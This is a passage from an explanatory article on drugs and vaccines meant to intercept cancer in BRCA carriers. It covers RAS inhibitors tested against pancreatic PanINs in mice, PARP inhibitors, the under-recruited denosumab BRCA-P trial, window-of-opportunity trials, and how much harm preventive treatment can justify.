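Drugs that block KRAS directly may be a faster way to remove PanINs. These lesions, which form in the lining of the pancreas's small ducts, are common in adults, and very few become cancer. The review *Early neoplastic lesions of the pancreas* cites estimates, based on DNA mutations, that cancer takes about 4 to 12 years to develop from an early ancestor cell or an advanced PanIN. Doctors would have plenty of time to intervene if they knew whom to treat.

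Penn Medicine's *New strategy intercepts pancreatic cancer by eliminating microscopic lesions* (2026) describes an experiment in mice that Minh Than, Ben Stanger, Robert Vonderheide and their colleagues published in *Science* on March 12. They tested two compounds from Revolution Medicines. Both attach to RAS proteins, a family that includes KRAS, when the proteins are in the "on" state. RMC-9945 blocks only G12D, the most common KRAS mutation in pancreatic cancer. RMC-7977 blocks many forms of RAS, including the normal ones.

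The mice were engineered to carry the G12D mutation and a harmful TP53 mutation in the pancreas. They develop PanINs at about 6 to 9 weeks of age and later get cancer. Treatment began after the PanINs had formed but before tumors appeared.

After ten daily doses, the mice had fewer lesions than untreated mice, and more of the remaining abnormal cells were dying. After 28 days the reduction was greater. *Active RAS inhibition intercepts pancreas cancer in mice* (Than, Dequiedt and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, reports the direction of these changes but not the number of lesions. The team confirmed the ten-day result by reconstructing whole pancreases in three dimensions from thin slices, which made them less likely to have missed lesions between slices.

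The researchers then stopped treatment after 28 days in some mice to see how long the benefit lasted. All of these mice eventually developed tumors, according to a summary of the study in the Institut national du cancer's *Pancreatic Cancer Interception with RAS Inhibition Improves Survival*. With RMC-7977, tumors appeared an average of 36.5 days later than in untreated mice, and the mice survived 1.2 times as long. The ASCO Post's *Preclinical Study in Mice Addresses a Question* reports a larger gain from four weeks of treatment, with a median survival of 199 days compared with 120. That is about 1.7 times as long. The larger figure may be for RMC-9945, which worked better in this part of the study.

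Other mice received RMC-7977 every other week over the long term. The researchers compared them with untreated mice and with mice that got the drug only after they had a tumor.

| Treatment with RMC-7977 | Median survival |
|---|---|
| None | 138 days |
| After a tumor appeared | 200 days |
| Every other week, starting before tumors | 376 days |

Mice treated early therefore survived nearly twice as long as those treated later. If these figures are ages at death, as they appear to be, lead-time bias can't explain the difference. But the mice treated early also received the drug for much longer, so the experiment didn't test the effect of starting date alone.

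The drug delayed cancer but did not reliably prevent it. Half of the mice on long-term treatment had developed a tumor or died by 329 days, compared with 105 days for untreated mice. Tumors that developed despite treatment were as aggressive as usual in these animals, although they still responded somewhat to the drug. The researchers found no sign that early treatment made later tumors grow faster, which would have been a serious argument against it.

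The study's funders included the National Institutes of Health, the Basser Center and Revolution Medicines. Than, Stanger and Vonderheide are inventors on a provisional patent application for related work.

### What separates the mouse study from human use

These mice were all bound to get pancreatic cancer unless something else killed them first, but at least nine in ten BRCA2 carriers who took the drug would never have developed the cancer anyway. Mice also need treatment only for months, while people might have to take the drug every other week for a decade if they needed it for as long as a PanIN can take to become cancer.

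Side effects over such a period are hard to predict. According to *KRAS*, a review of the gene's role in pancreatic cancer, researchers had expected drugs like RMC-7977 to be toxic because they also block normal RAS, which healthy cells use to control growth. Patients have tolerated daraxonrasib, a closely related drug, better than expected. *Broad-Spectrum RAS Inhibition in Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* lists mostly mild to moderate rash, diarrhea and nausea. Daraxonrasib has since improved survival in people with advanced pancreatic cancer. They can reasonably put up with a rash to live longer, but a healthy person may not want to live with one for years. A drug like RMC-9945, which does not block normal RAS, might have milder side effects, but it would not work on PanINs with other KRAS mutations.

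Doctors also can't see PanINs, so they could not choose patients by their lesions or check whether the treatment had worked. A project led from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute is trying to change this. The Mark Foundation's *Detection and Interception of KRAS-Mutant Pancreatic Cancer Using Small Molecule RAS(ON) Inhibitors* (2026) describes how researchers will attach a radioactive label to RAS inhibitors and use a PET scanner to see where the drugs collect. A single PanIN is probably too small to show up, but the scan might measure all the lesions together. The team will also examine pancreatic tissue from cancer patients who take a RAS inhibitor before surgery, since PanINs are often present near a tumor. This should give the first direct evidence of whether the drugs clear PanINs in people.

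Penn wants to begin with high-risk patients whose doctors are already monitoring pancreatic cysts. Cysts are larger than PanINs and show up on scans, so researchers can measure whether they shrink. Surgeons usually remove cysts that grow too big. The Basser Center for BRCA says a KRAS trial "has been designed". The National Cancer Institute's *Changing the natural history of pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma with cancer interception strategies* (2026) describes a federal research grant to Stanger that includes a trial in high-risk patients before surgery. If the approach works, Penn expects BRCA carriers to be among the people it suits best.

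### PARP inhibitors

In Penn's example of future care, a carrier might take a PARP inhibitor at 55. Unlike the KRAS drugs, PARP inhibitors take advantage of the BRCA defect.

PARP is an enzyme that helps repair breaks in one of DNA's two strands. The drug blocks PARP and traps it on the DNA. When the cell copies its DNA before dividing, the copying machinery runs into the trapped enzyme, which can lead to a break through both strands. A healthy cell can repair that break accurately with its BRCA proteins, but a cell with no working copy of BRCA1 or BRCA2 cannot, and it dies if enough breaks build up. Geneticists call this synthetic lethality, meaning that the cell can survive the loss of either kind of repair but not both.

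Most of a carrier's cells still have one working copy of the affected BRCA gene, so they can survive PARP inhibitors. This makes the drugs tolerable for carriers with cancer, but it limits their use for prevention, because they can kill only cells that have already lost that copy.

The order of mutations therefore matters. If TP53 mutates before the second BRCA copy is lost, as may happen in the fallopian tube, a p53 signature could survive the treatment and later lose its remaining BRCA copy. Doctors might have to repeat the treatment periodically to kill newly vulnerable cells. Some abnormal cells could also survive because a further mutation restores the BRCA protein, a known cause of resistance in cancers.

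Repeated treatment might also do harm. PARP inhibitors often cause nausea, tiredness and anemia, and in rare cases patients develop leukemia or a related bone marrow disease. A more speculative concern is that the drugs could damage cells without killing them, adding mutations to the tissue doctors were trying to protect. Pathania and colleagues found that cells with one faulty BRCA1 copy are poor at rescuing stalled DNA copying, and PARP inhibitors cause more copying to stall. Researchers would need to rule out this risk of added mutations before giving healthy carriers the drugs for long periods.

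### The denosumab trial

Denosumab has come closest of these treatments to a proper test of prevention in carriers. Doctors already use this antibody to treat osteoporosis and to protect bones when cancer has spread to them. It blocks RANK ligand, a signal that affects both bone and breast cells. In laboratory studies, BRCA1 mutations made breast cells, including the type thought to give rise to the cancers, unusually sensitive to this signal, according to Breast Cancer Trials' *The BRCA-P Clinical Trial*. Blocking the signal might therefore stop a cancer from starting, whether or not the cells had lost their second BRCA1 copy.

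The international BRCA-P trial set out to test this in 2,918 women aged 25 to 55 with a BRCA1 mutation and no history of breast cancer. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Study to determine the preventive effect of denosumab on breast cancer* (2022), describes a plan to give half the women a 120-milligram injection of denosumab every six months for five years and the other half a placebo. Researchers would then follow everyone for another five years and compare how many in each group developed breast cancer, including early cancers still confined to the milk ducts.

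The trial stopped recruiting in December 2024, according to Breast Cancer Trials' *Our clinical trials*, more than five years after the first site opened in Austria. Breast Cancer Trials puts the worldwide total at 364 women, an eighth of the number planned, including three in Britain. Some records are out of date, and ctis.eu's *BRCA-P* still lists the European sites as recruiting.

The trial is probably too small to settle the question. If 7% of the placebo group developed breast cancer in five years, as in the BOADICEA study, there would be about 13 cases. If denosumab halved the risk, the other group would have about 6, for a total of 19. By the formula used earlier for screening trials, researchers need about 65 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction that large. Another five years of follow-up at the same rate would bring the total to 38, which is still too few. Younger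 BRCA1 carriers may have a somewhat higher risk, but the trial would probably detect only a very large benefit.

The women are still in follow-up. DataLookout's *Studying the Effect of Denosumab on Preventing Breast Cancer* gives July 2027 as the estimated date for the main data from the American part of the trial. The results may still help show how healthy carriers tolerate the drug. The British registry lists low blood calcium and muscle and bone pain as side effects that may affect more than one person in ten. Damage to the jawbone may affect one to ten in a hundred, and unusual fractures of the thigh bone one to ten in a thousand. These rates may overstate the risk in BRCA-P, where women get the drug every six months, because patients whose cancer has spread to their bones usually get the same dose every four weeks.

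### Window-of-opportunity trials

BRCA-P shows why Penn wants a faster way to choose which drugs to test in large trials. The Grays' gift is meant to support window-of-opportunity trials, in which a carrier would typically take a drug for a few weeks or months before preventive surgery, and pathologists would then examine the removed breasts or fallopian tubes.

The researchers can measure how much of the drug reached the tissue, how many cells were dividing and which immune cells were present. For the breast, they can take a small biopsy at the start and compare it with the tissue removed later. They can't easily do this for the fallopian tubes, so they would have to assign some women to a placebo or no treatment and compare the groups.

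These trials can be small if they measure something that nearly every participant has, such as dividing breast cells. Counting lesions would take far more people. If 20% of carriers have a p53 signature at surgery and a drug halves that share, a trial would need about 200 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a halving of STIC, which pathologists find in up to 3% of high-risk women at surgery, it would need about 1,500 in each group.

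Measuring cell division is quicker, but it may not predict cancer. In a small earlier study, three monthly injections of denosumab reduced the share of dividing cells in carriers' breast tissue. This was a good reason to run BRCA-P, but it did not show whether fewer women would get cancer. A short trial can also miss problems that appear only after years of use. Window trials are therefore better suited to rejecting drugs than to proving they work, since a drug with no effect on the tissue is unlikely to be worth testing in thousands of women.

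Penn's vaccine trial already uses part of the design by collecting tissue from participants who later have preventive surgery. This lets researchers learn more from a small study without extra operations.

### How much harm is acceptable

The Cancer Research Institute's *Before Cancer Takes Hold* argues that interception must meet a higher safety standard than cancer treatment because many people who receive it would never have become ill. How much higher the standard should be depends on a carrier's cancer risk and other options for managing it.

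If a drug halved the lifetime risk of a cancer but seriously harmed 1% of those who took it, giving it to 1,000 BRCA1 carriers with a 48% risk of ovarian cancer would prevent 240 cancers and seriously harm 10 people. Giving it to 1,000 BRCA2 carriers with a 6% risk of pancreatic cancer would prevent 30 cancers and also seriously harm 10 people. That might still be worthwhile, because only about 13% of people with pancreatic cancer survive for five years. But if the drug reduced the risk of pancreatic cancer by only a tenth, it would prevent 6 cancers and seriously harm 10 people.

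Women at risk of ovarian cancer also have the option of surgery. Removing the ovaries and fallopian tubes lowers the risk by as much as 90%, which would prevent about 430 of the 480 cancers in the first group. Women who took the drug instead would therefore have about 190 more cancers per 1,000, even if the drug were perfectly safe. For a woman who would refuse surgery anyway, the drug's 50% reduction could still be well worth having. No comparable operation is available for the pancreas, because removing it causes diabetes and serious digestive problems. A moderately effective drug would be easier to justify there, provided doctors could identify people whose risk was high enough.

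It also matters whether a treatment can be stopped. If a RAS inhibitor causes a rash, the person can stop taking it, and the rash will usually clear. A vaccine is more convenient because its effects last, but a doctor can't withdraw it if the T cells begin to attack healthy tissue. The T cells induced by the KRAS vaccine persisted for up to two years. That is reassuring when the vaccine's target is absent from healthy cells, but a telomerase vaccine needs closer monitoring.

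The first safety results will come from small groups. If none of the 44 people in Penn's vaccine trial has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 participants with no such reaction. To judge the vaccine's safety for the carriers who most want to postpone surgery, they would also have to include younger women and follow them through any later pregnancies.

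Carriers may hold preventive drugs to a stricter standard than researchers do, as their low use of tamoxifen suggests. Few would probably take a new drug with similar side effects unless it worked considerably better or they needed it only for a short time.
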